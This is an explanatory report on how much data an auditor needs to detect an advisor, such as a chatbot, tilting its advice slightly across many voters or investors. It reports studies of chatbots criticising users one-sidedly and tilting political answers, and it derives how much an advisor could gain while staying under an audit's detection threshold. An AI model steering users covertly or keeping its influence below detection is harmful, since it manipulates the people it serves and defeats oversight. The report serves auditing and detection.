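# Statistical power to detect steering spread thinly across many receivers

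## The problem, the terms and a worked example

An advisor that reaches many people, such as a voting guide, a financial newsletter, a recommendation system or a chatbot, can steer them by tilting its advice slightly toward one option for everyone who asks. Each person's behavior then changes too little to distinguish from chance, but the combined changes can decide a close election or move a price. The question is how much data, and what kind, an outsider needs to detect the tilt.

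Advisors on this scale already exist. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). There is also evidence that chatbots tilt their advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to pick a side, then had a simulated user who leaned one way ask, in a new conversation, for help thinking through the same question. The replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's pick, and 16% of the time when the user leaned toward it. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model did not mention a view of its own.

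A gap of 30 percentage points is easy to find, but much fainter tilts also occur. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, reports a Princeton field audit from the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. In it, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a vote outright. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, so a reader of a single answer would have had little to notice.

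### Terms

An *advisor* is a person or system that sends information or recommendations to many receivers. A *receiver* is a person or software agent that gets these messages and then acts. Each message is a *signal*. The *outcome* is what receivers do afterwards, such as a vote, a purchase or a trade, or the total of these. *Steering* is a systematic tilt in the signals toward an outcome that the advisor, or someone behind it, wants. An *auditor* tests for steering and needs a *baseline*, which is the distribution that signals or outcomes would have without steering.

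In the Princeton audit, the researchers were the auditor, ChatGPT's answers were the signals, and the answers with memory off were the baseline. The researchers found that answers to Democratic and Republican users tilted toward the user's own party. Nothing in the audit suggests that anyone wanted this, so the tilt is not steering in the sense used here.

Much of this vocabulary comes from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what a receiver will learn in order to change what the receiver does. It uses "signal" for the whole rule that generates messages, whereas in this report the word means a single message. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris) places this one-sender, one-receiver problem within a wider theory of how to design the information people act on.

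Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows that steering does not require lying. A prosecutor wants convictions, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor may design the investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best design incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. An investigation that revealed everything would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. An auditor would find no false statements in the prosecutor's reports, but could find the steering quickly by comparing the conviction rate with the 30% baseline, if that baseline were known.

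### One million receivers

Suppose one million receivers each choose once between A and B, such as two candidates or two products. Without steering, each receiver picks A with probability 50%. Steering raises that probability to 50.5%. The difference is the *per-person shift*, written ε, which here is 0.005.

Steering then raises the expected number of A choices from 500,000 to 505,000. B loses the same 5,000 choices, so the margin between A and B shifts by 10,000. On average, only one receiver in 200 chooses differently because of the advisor.

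### How a test works

A statistical test compares two hypotheses. The *null hypothesis* is that there is no steering, so the receiver picks A with probability 0.5. The *alternative hypothesis* is that there is steering of a stated size, here enough to raise that probability to 0.505. Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a rule for when to report steering.

Any such rule can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a report of steering when there is none. Statisticians call this a Type I error and write its probability as α, the significance level. A *missed detection* is a failure to report steering that is present. This is a Type II error, and its probability is β. The *power* of the test is 1 − β, the probability that it detects steering of the stated size. A stricter rule causes fewer false alarms but more missed detections. If the kind of data is fixed, reducing both requires more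 data.

Suppose an auditor watches one receiver make 100 choices and reports steering if the receiver picks A at least 59 times. An unsteered receiver does that 4.4% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. A steered receiver does it about 5.5% of the time, which is the test's power. The power is barely above the false-alarm rate, and the test misses the steering about 19 times in 20.

These rates describe the rule over many uses. The significance level is a long-run proportion of false alarms and does not apply to any single result (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). For a single result, researchers usually report the *p-value*, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were correct. For a receiver who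 picks A 56 times in 100, the p-value is about 0.14. Researchers call a result *significant* when its p-value is at or below the chosen α, often 0.05.

The test is one-sided because the auditor suspects steering toward A specifically, so only an excess of A counts as evidence. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) consider a one-sided test appropriate when the question has a direction.

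### How many choices the auditor needs

Suppose one receiver makes m independent choices, each with the same probability of A. The auditor looks at the share that went to A.

Without steering, the share varies around 0.5. A single choice has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the share over m choices has standard deviation √(0.25/m), or 0.5/√m. When m is large, the share approximately follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To hold the false-alarm rate at α, the auditor reports steering only if the share exceeds

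0.5 + z_α × 0.5/√m,

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645.

With steering, the share varies around 0.5 + ε. Its standard deviation hardly changes, since 0.505 × 0.495 is 0.249975. For the share to clear the threshold with probability 1 − β, its new center has to lie z_β standard deviations above the threshold. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. The distance between the two centers must therefore cover both margins:

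ε = (z_α + z_β) × 0.5/√m.

Solving for m gives the sample size for a known baseline of 50%:

m = (z_α + z_β)² × 0.25 / ε².

For other baselines, p(1 − p) takes the place of 0.25, as long as the shift is small.

Researchers commonly use a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. At these values, (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18, so the auditor needs 6.18 × 0.25 / 0.000025, or about 62,000 choices.

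*Sample sizes required*, a handbook page written for factories by the US standards agency NIST, derives a slightly more exact version. It uses a separate standard deviation for each hypothesis and recommends adding 1/ε to the result to correct for choices coming in whole numbers. The answer is still about 62,000. In NIST's example, a manager wants to detect a rise in the share of defective products from 10% to 20%. The manager accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the change, and needs to inspect about 112 items.

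The factory needs so few items because it is looking for a shift 20 times as large. The formula divides by the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the sample needed. If steering moved our receiver from 50% to 55%, the auditor would need about 620 choices. If it moved the receiver by only a quarter of a percentage point, the auditor would need almost 250,000.

Stricter standards increase the number of choices needed further, though less sharply. An auditor who might publicly accuse a company or a candidate could want a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%, which requires about 130,000 choices.

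### One receiver is not enough

No one casts 62,000 votes. The political scientist Barry Burden notes that in many parts of the United States a ballot holds a dozen contests or many more. At a dozen per ballot, one voter would have to fill in more than 5,000 ballots to cast that many votes.

Purchases are more frequent, but still not frequent enough. US consumers made an average of 47 payments a month in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026). At that rate, one consumer would take about 110 years to make 62,000 payments. Even this is an underestimate, because it treats every payment as a choice between A and B on which the advisor had given advice. The table shows how slowly power grows for an auditor who records every payment of one steered consumer.

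| Record of one receiver | Choices | Standard deviation of the share of A | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 564 | 2.1 percentage points | 8% |
| 10 years | 5,640 | 0.7 percentage points | 19% |
| 50 years | 28,200 | 0.3 percentage points | 51% |
| 110 years | about 62,000 | 0.2 percentage points | 80% |

The steering moves the share by half a percentage point. After a year of payments, chance alone typically moves it by about four times as much. A more sophisticated test would not help, because under these assumptions the number of A choices contains all the record's information about the receiver's probability of choosing A.

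### What a negative result means

An auditor who tests one receiver will therefore almost always find nothing significant, with or without steering. The auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the advisor is clean. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a test may have had little chance of detecting an effect, and cites Altman and Bland's well-known paper "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

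The mistake is common, even among people with training. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist. How researchers present a result makes some difference. Lytsy and colleagues describe research on Australian students in which 39% read a non-significant test result as "no effect", against 13% when they saw a confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

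The 100-choice test gives a negative result for 95.6% of unsteered receivers and about 94.5% of steered ones, so a negative result is only 1.01 times as likely without steering as with it. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence for the null hypothesis.

Halsey says that to support a claim of no meaningful steering, an auditor has to name the smallest shift that would matter, then test whether the data rule out shifts of that size or larger. If a receiver picks A exactly 50 times in 100, the 90% confidence interval still runs from about 42% to 58%, so the data fit a shift of up to 8 percentage points, 16 times the steering in the example. Ruling out a shift of 0.5 percentage points toward A, with the same error rates as before, again takes about 62,000 choices, because the calculation is the same with the two hypotheses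 swapped.

An auditor who finds more choices of A than expected may have found steering, or may have started from a wrong baseline. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small p-value does not show which assumption is wrong.

Since one receiver cannot supply enough data, the auditor has to pool the choices of many. The example with one million receivers makes four assumptions that favor the auditor:

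- Steering pushes every receiver in the same direction, toward A.
- The auditor tests one hypothesis, chosen before seeing the data.
- Receivers choose independently of one another.
- The auditor knows the baseline, which is exactly 50%.

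## How small pushes add up in an election or a market

Whether weak steering changes a result depends on how many people the advisor reaches and how close the result would otherwise have been.

### From a per-person shift to a margin

Let N be the number of voters, q the share of them who get the advisor's messages, and ε the average per-person shift among those who do. Steering toward A adds N × q × ε votes to A's expected total. B loses the same number, so the margin changes by twice as much:

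change in margin = 2 × N × q × ε.

In the example, N is one million, q is 1 and ε is 0.005, which gives 10,000 votes. Steering reverses a result when this number exceeds B's lead. The table shows the shift that would erase B's lead in two contests with one million voters each.

| Result without steering (B to A) | B's lead | Shift needed if all voters get the advice | Shift needed if 8% of voters do |
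|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% to 49.9% | 2,000 votes | 0.1 percentage points | 1.25 percentage points |
| 55% to 45% | 100,000 votes | 5 percentage points | impossible |

The 8% is the share of respondents who said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. It comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, as reported in Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). An advisor with that reach could not overturn the wide contest even if all its receivers voted for A.

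Florida has had both close and lopsided presidential elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so 269 Bush voters switching to Al Gore would have reversed the result. If an advisor had reached 8% of voters and shifted half a percentage point of their vote from one candidate to the other, the margin would have moved by about 4,800 votes. In 2024, Donald Trump won Florida by about 1.4 million votes out of nearly 11 million. The same shift across all voters would have moved that margin by only about 110,000.

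Steering that could tip an election is also harder to detect when the margin is narrow, because a smaller shift can change the result and an auditor needs more choices to detect it. If everyone gets the advice, the shift that matters in the wide contest is 5 percentage points, which takes about 620 choices to detect at the error rates used earlier. In the close contest it is 0.1 percentage points, which takes about 1.5 million choices, more than the number of votes cast.

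### How many voters ask chatbots

Few conversations with chatbots are about elections, and users very rarely ask for a voting recommendation. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

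These figures are shares of conversations, whereas q is a share of people. Someone who has 20 conversations a week, each with a 0.51% chance of concerning an election, has about a 10% chance of at least one such conversation that week. The actual share of users who have one is probably lower, because people who ask about elections are likely to ask more than once. Still, a topic in half a percent of conversations can reach far more than half a percent of users over a campaign.

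Use also rises sharply as people prepare to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of US conversations in the app on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the October share. The spring primaries had a smaller effect. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Most political conversations in that data produced an explanation, an analysis or a summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

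An advisor can steer without recommending anyone, however, because it chooses which facts to present. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, who spent hours going over a ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell Johnson how to vote, then offered to compare the candidates on whatever criteria he chose. Several voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for lesser offices, which get little news coverage. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. In such contests both q and ε may be higher than in a presidential race, because voters know less and have fewer other sources.

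These figures show only how far steering could reach, not that chatbots are steering voters toward one side. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying chatbots' election answers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias, according to Hsu's New York Times report, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

If 8% of a million voters are exposed and exposure raises their support for candidate A by half a percentage point, A gains 400 votes and the margin moves by 800, or 0.08% of the votes cast. When voters choose independently, each with a 50% chance of choosing A, the margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. Moving its mean by 800 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 79%. Real election results vary much more than this because news and economic conditions affect many voters at once, so the same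 800 votes would usually change A's chances by less.

### When people pass the tilt on

The formula counts only the people the advisor reaches directly, but those people also talk to one another, and the advisor may edit what they say. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when language models rewrite the posts people read on a social network.

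They first measured the tilt by giving nine models from five families human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, and asking the models to draft a post or improve one. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. A set of text classifiers then scored each original and each rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). For the main analysis, they kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, reasoning that people would not publish a post that contradicted their views.

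One of Google's Gemma models still shifted posts toward "in favor" on every topic in the post-improvement test except atheism, where it shifted them toward "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the tilt was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The models' stated opinions predicted the tilt only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion when asked but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction, so an auditor who only asked for their views would have got the direction wrong.

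To see what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, published by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, the person's new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion and the opinions in other people's posts. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, measures stubbornness. The adaptation is that people see the posts after the AI has edited them:

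new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of edited opinions.

In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion x toward a fixed point ν, so that the edited opinion is m × x + (1 − m) × ν. The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit. This has the same effect as adding an invisible neighbor who always holds opinion ν to everyone's network.

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.6 and m is 0.9. A single round of editing then moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. If λ is 0.3, readers give other people's posts a weight of 0.7, so their own opinions move by 0.007. They then write new posts from these shifted opinions, and the AI edits those too. Each round adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of what the round before it added. The additions sum to

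0.007 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.019,

which is almost twice the one-off bias. In general, when everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's total influence on others is the same, opinions settle at a point where the average has moved by

one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)).

The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With λ at 0.6 and the same editing, the final shift is about 0.006, less than the one-off bias. Amplification is therefore largest when editing is light and people are easily influenced.

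The simulations dropped several of these simplifications. They used a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower connections, and a tilt estimated from the Gemma model's edits. Stubbornness varied from person to person, and only some users let the AI edit their posts. When 60% of users did, the long-run average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of the AI's tilt. The shift was largest when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favored the minority. It was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias.

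That figure is the largest that a model produced across many settings, and it measures opinions, which do not translate directly into votes. The study simulated its users and did not observe anyone changing their mind. Simulated users who adopted the AI published every edit, and their readers took each edited post at face value. Real users can reject a suggestion, and events outside the network also influence them. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users on a platform. Until someone runs one, the result supports only the narrower conclusion that adding up the direct shifts can underestimate the total effect.

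Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether a platform could control such a tilt. They used X's published instructions to recreate the social network's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok gives background on a post. They ran it five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Each run produced three statements, and another language model classified all 1,170. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the statements backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most statements backed the post and only 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated runs, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

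They then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. A guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining gap was not significant. The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so it is only weak evidence about Grok's answers in general. But it shows that a single sentence in a system's instructions can tilt the answers to everyone who uses the system, whether or not whoever wrote the sentence intended that.

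### Steering with true messages

Adding up per-person tilts can also miss steering altogether. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) analyzes a majority vote in which the better choice depends on a fact that nobody knows for certain, such as whether a merger put to a shareholder vote would be profitable. Each shareholder has some private information. A few always vote for mergers and a few always vote against. The others vote for this one if they think it is likely enough to be profitable, and they differ in how likely that must be.

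Without a sender's influence, a large group of such voters almost always reaches the result it would have reached if everyone had known the truth. This is a modern version of the Condorcet jury theorem. A sender cannot change the result with a public announcement, or with private messages that are independent of one another given the truth. To change it, the sender has to send private messages that are correlated across voters.

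With such messages, Heese and Lauermann prove, a sender can bring about any result for each possible state of the world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The sender can even make voters reject profitable mergers and approve unprofitable ones. The method works as follows:

1. Nearly always, the sender gives every voter the same correct message, "good" for a profitable merger and "bad" for an unprofitable one.
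2. On rare occasions, the sender gives almost everyone a message with no information, and gives a few voters the wrong message.
3. Voters know this rule, but each sees only their own message and cannot tell which case they are in.

A vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied, which makes the voter *pivotal*. A voter who cares about the result should therefore consider what would be true if there were a tie. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, a tie is evidence of the rare case, because voters with little information disagree more. The message "good" is wrong in that case, so voters who read it vote against the merger. Nearly everyone reads "good" when the merger really is profitable, so profitable mergers fail.

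An auditor who checked the messages in such an election would nearly always find them all true. The steering is in how the messages relate to one another across voters and cases, so neither a single voter's messages nor the average message would reveal it.

The theorem proves that the sender's result occurs "in some equilibrium", meaning at least one set of voting strategies in which nobody can do better by changing their own strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and the theorem does not prove that voters would settle on this one or that every other one would give the same result. If all voters simply believed their messages, profitable mergers would pass.

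The theorem also depends on voters reinterpreting what they have been told on the assumption that their own vote is pivotal. Few people are likely to do this, because a pivotal vote is so rare. In the example with one million independent voters and no steering, a given vote is pivotal about once in 1,250 elections. Heese and Lauermann partly answer this concern with a numerical example in which persuasion still works when a large share of voters take their messages at face value. They also show that the sender needs almost no ability to commit to the rule in advance and no detailed knowledge of the voters. Even so, the theorem is better evidence about what an outsider can rule out than about what senders can do in practice. Heese and Lauermann note that an observer who cannot rule out extra private information cannot rule out any election result.

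### When the total is less than the sum

In ordinary elections, the total is smaller partly because many people ignore advice. ε is an average over everyone who gets the messages, so if only one in five listens, those who do must shift by 2.5 percentage points to produce an average shift of half a point. In Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 63% of US adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

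A chatbot can also sway users on a subject only if the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that when a chatbot was set up to argue covertly about one economic policy for eight weeks, 40% of the assigned users never encountered the policy in their conversations.

The effects of steering also fade. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that spoke favorably of social media moved users' attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.10. If the effect on votes faded at the same rate, steering that would move the margin by 10,000 votes on the day of the advice would move it by about 6,000 in an election three weeks later. An advisor can avoid much of this loss by steering just before people vote, which is also when they ask for advice most often.

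Other sources can cancel the steering. If a second advisor reaches as many voters and shifts them equally far toward B, the margin does not move. But competition between chatbots gives only weak protection. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar tilts across model families, perhaps because companies train their models on much of the same text. A voter who consults several advisors that lean the same way gets the same push from each.

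### Prices respond to the total

In a market, steering does not have to overcome a lead. Suppose one million investors each buy or sell one share, and steering raises the probability of buying from 50% to 50.5%. Purchases then exceed sales by 10,000 shares on average. Without steering, the difference would average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000, so steering shifts the average by ten standard deviations even though each investor's order looks ordinary.

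Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) explains why such a total moves the price. In the model's simplest version, one trader knows what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers take the other side of all these orders and set the price. They see only the net total and cannot tell which orders came from the informed trader. When purchases exceed sales, the informed trader is more likely to be buying, so market makers raise the price to their best estimate of the asset's value given the total.

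Kyle shows that in equilibrium the price moves in proportion to net orders:

price change = k × net orders, where k = σ_v / (2σ_u).

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, as market makers see it before trading, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. Each order moves the price further when σ_v is larger, because the informed trader may know more, and less when σ_u is larger, because market makers learn less from it. The 2 arises because the informed trader, hiding among the noise traders, chooses orders that vary exactly as much as theirs.

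The steered investors have no special information about the asset, so they are noise traders with σ_u equal to 1,000. If σ_v is $1, then k is $1/2,000 and each share of net buying adds 0.05 cents to the price. The extra 10,000 shares add $5, although nothing about the asset has changed. Anyone who owned the asset before the steering began could sell at a profit.

A $5 rise is unrealistically large because it assumes that market makers suspect nothing. Without steering, the net total of all orders would have a standard deviation of about 1,400 shares, so market makers would notice a surplus of 10,000. If they knew its cause and exact size, they would subtract it, and the price would not move on average. If they knew only that surges of about this size sometimes occurred in either direction, they could treat them as additional noise. If the surges had a standard deviation of 10,000 shares,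 k would fall to about a tenth of its former value, and the same steering would add about 50 cents to the price.

Informed traders can also offset part of the price rise. If an informed trader knows about the steering and market makers don't suspect it, then with k unchanged the trader profits most by selling 5,000 more shares than otherwise, which halves the rise to $2.50. Several competing informed traders would cancel more of it. Any remaining rise lasts only until the asset's true value becomes public.

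## Pooling when everyone is pushed the same way

The auditor can treat the choices of many receivers as if a single receiver had made them all if four assumptions hold: steering pushes everyone toward A, the auditor tests only for a push toward A, receivers choose independently, and the baseline is exactly 50%.

### The pooled test

Let n receivers make one choice each, and let X be the number who pick A. Without steering, X averages n/2. The share of A has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, as before, so X has one of √n/2. The test statistic z measures how many standard deviations X lies above n/2:

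z = (X − n/2) / (√n/2).

Without steering, z varies around 0. With steering, X averages n/2 + nε, so z averages

nε / (√n/2) = 2ε√n.

With one million receivers and a shift of half a percentage point, the expected z is 2 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 10. An auditor who reports steering when z exceeds 1.645, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate, would almost always detect steering of this size. With a threshold of 5, the auditor would raise a false alarm in about one in 3.5 million tests and would miss the steering about as rarely.

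The auditor does not need data on everyone. For 80% power, 2ε√n must equal 1.645 + 0.842, which again takes about 62,000 choices. These can now come from a random sample of about 6% of the million receivers, with one choice each, so pooling gives the auditor 80% power even though no single record does.

| Receivers in the sample | Extra choices of A, on average | Standard deviation of the count | Average z | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
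|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 26% |
| 62,000 | 310 | 124 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Pooling works because steering pushes everyone the same way, while chance deviations partly cancel. With 100 times as many receivers, steering adds 100 times as many choices of A, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold. For a baseline p other than 50%, the average z is ε√n / √(p(1 − p)), which also grows in proportion to √n.

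The test needs only the total, so an auditor can apply it to an election with a secret ballot. An auditor who has individual records should still add up all the choices instead of testing each receiver separately and counting the positives. Suppose each receiver makes 100 choices and, as in the earlier test, counts as positive with at least 59 choices of A. Steering raises the share of positives from 4.4% to about 5.5%, and detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 2,700 receivers. Adding up all the choices takes only 620 receivers, because counting positives ignores how far each receiver was from the threshold.

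Knowing who received the advice also raises power. If steering shifts 8% of the million voters by half a percentage point, the average shift across all voters is only 0.04 points. A test on everyone has an average z of 0.8 and a power of 20%. A test on just the 80,000 who got the advice has an average z of 2.8 and a power of 88%, because the other 920,000 voters add chance variation but no effect.

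### Small effects in real data

A coin-flipping experiment is close to the running example. A physical model by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicts that a coin tossed by hand lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, with 350,757 flips by 48 people. Most of them flipped thousands of times, yet the 95% interval for a person's own flips included 50% for about three-quarters of them. Together, they got 178,079 same-side landings, or 50.8%. That is about 2,700 more than half, and the standard deviation for fair flips is 296, so z is about 9.

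This calculation assumes that everyone has the same bias, but individual rates ranged from 49% to 60%. Bartoš and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor in favor of a same-side bias was about 10¹⁷ when they treated all flips as alike. It fell to 2,359, which is still strong evidence, when they allowed for differences between people.

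Pooling has also revealed a small effect on voting. On Election Day 2012, Facebook showed most of its adult US users messages encouraging them to vote. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched 15 million users to public records of who had voted. They estimated that the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points and directly brought roughly 90,000 more people to the polls.

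Despite the huge sample, the result was only just significant (p = 0.027) because the baseline group was small. About 14.5 million people were assigned both kinds of message, but only 150,139 were assigned neither. If the same people had been split evenly between the two groups, the same effect would have been about ten times its standard error.

Many studies have too little data to find the effect they are looking for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether the biases of language models were passing to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Its 179 questions gave it 23% power to detect an effect of the size it observed. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would give 80% power, which looks too low. The observed effect was 0.92 standard errors, and 80% power requires about 2.5, which is 2.7 times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square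 root of the sample size, the study would need 2.7² times as much data, or about 1,300 questions.

### No test can do much better

Information theory limits how faint a steering effect any test can detect, including more sophisticated tests such as those that look for patterns in the order of the choices. The argument has four steps.

Any test for steering, whatever calculations it involves, is positive for some possible data sets and negative for others. Let R be the event that the test is positive. The probability of R is α without steering and equals the power with steering. The test is useful only to the extent that these two probabilities differ.

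**Measure the evidence in one choice.** In the example, a choice of A is 0.505/0.5 = 1.01 times as likely with steering as without it, and a choice of B is 0.99 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about +0.00995 and −0.01005, so an A and a B almost cancel. A steered receiver picks A slightly more often, which leaves an average of about 0.00005 per choice. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. In general it is

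D = (0.5 + ε) × ln(1 + 2ε) + (0.5 − ε) × ln(1 − 2ε).

For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Substituting this gives D ≈ 2ε².

When receivers choose independently, the probability of all their choices is the product of the individual probabilities, so the logarithms add. The divergence for n receivers is therefore about 2nε², which is 0.005 for 100 receivers and 50 for a million.

**Turn divergence into power.** Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, applies to any event. Twice the square of the difference between its probabilities under two hypotheses cannot exceed the divergence. For the event R this means

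2 × (power − α)² ≤ 2nε², so power ≤ α + ε√n.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses this argument to show how many flips it takes to identify a biased coin, and notes that the proof covers every decision rule at once. Its bound is twice as loose because it uses a rougher estimate of the divergence. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same steps to find how many human comparisons are needed to learn which of two options people prefer.

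With 1,000 receivers and a shift of half a percentage point, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have more than 21% power, and the pooled test has 9%. To reach 80% power, any test needs ε√n of at least 0.75, which takes 22,500 receivers. The pooled test needs 62,000, so the bound by itself does not rule out a test that needs about a third as much data.

No such test exists. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for a given false-alarm rate reports steering when the data are sufficiently more likely with steering than without it. In the example, that likelihood ratio is

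1.01^X × 0.99^(n − X).

The ratio depends only on X and rises with it, so the best test is the pooled test. This holds for any shift toward A, so the auditor does not need to know ε in advance. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit but is still useful when the best test is unknown or hard to calculate.

### The square-root limit

The auditor's limit also determines how much an advisor can gain before detection becomes likely. At 80% power, 2ε√n is 2.487, so ε is about 1.24/√n. Multiplying by n gives the number of choices gained:

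nε ≈ 1.24√n.

This gain is about 1,240 choices among one million receivers (0.12% of all choices) and 12,400 among 100 million (0.012%). A hundred times as many receivers allow only ten times the gain.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives the same relationship for audits that look for bias in the internal representations of language models. The weakest signal an audit can reliably find is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The law also appears in the theory of hidden communication. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that, for a broad class of channels, the amount of information someone can send without likely detection grows with the square root of the number of times the channel is used.

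Below the 80% threshold, power falls gradually. The table shows the pooled test's power for different amounts of steering among one million voters.

| Per-person shift | Extra votes for A | Change in the margin | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | 200 | 400 | 11% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 500 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 64% |
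| 0.124 percentage points | 1,240 | 2,490 | 80% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 5,000 | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

With a shift of 0.02 percentage points, ε is 0.0002 and z averages only 0.4. The information bound limits any test's power to 5% + 0.0002 × 1,000 = 25%. The pooled test's actual power is about 11%, so an auditor would miss this steering about nine times in ten. Because the race is otherwise even, the steering would still raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 66%, assuming voters choose independently and the margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes.

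An advisor who repeats such steering leaves more evidence each time. If the same 200 extra votes for A appeared in each of 39 similar elections, a single test on the pooled results would have 80% power. To stay equally hard to detect over many elections, the advisor would have to steer less in each one. The total gain could still grow, but only with the square root of the number of elections.

### Which contests are close enough

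Steering at the 80% threshold can overcome a lead of up to about 2.49√n votes, which is twice the number of votes gained. That is 0.25% of the vote in an electorate of one million and 0.025% in one of 100 million. Only very close contests have leads this small, but such contests do occur.

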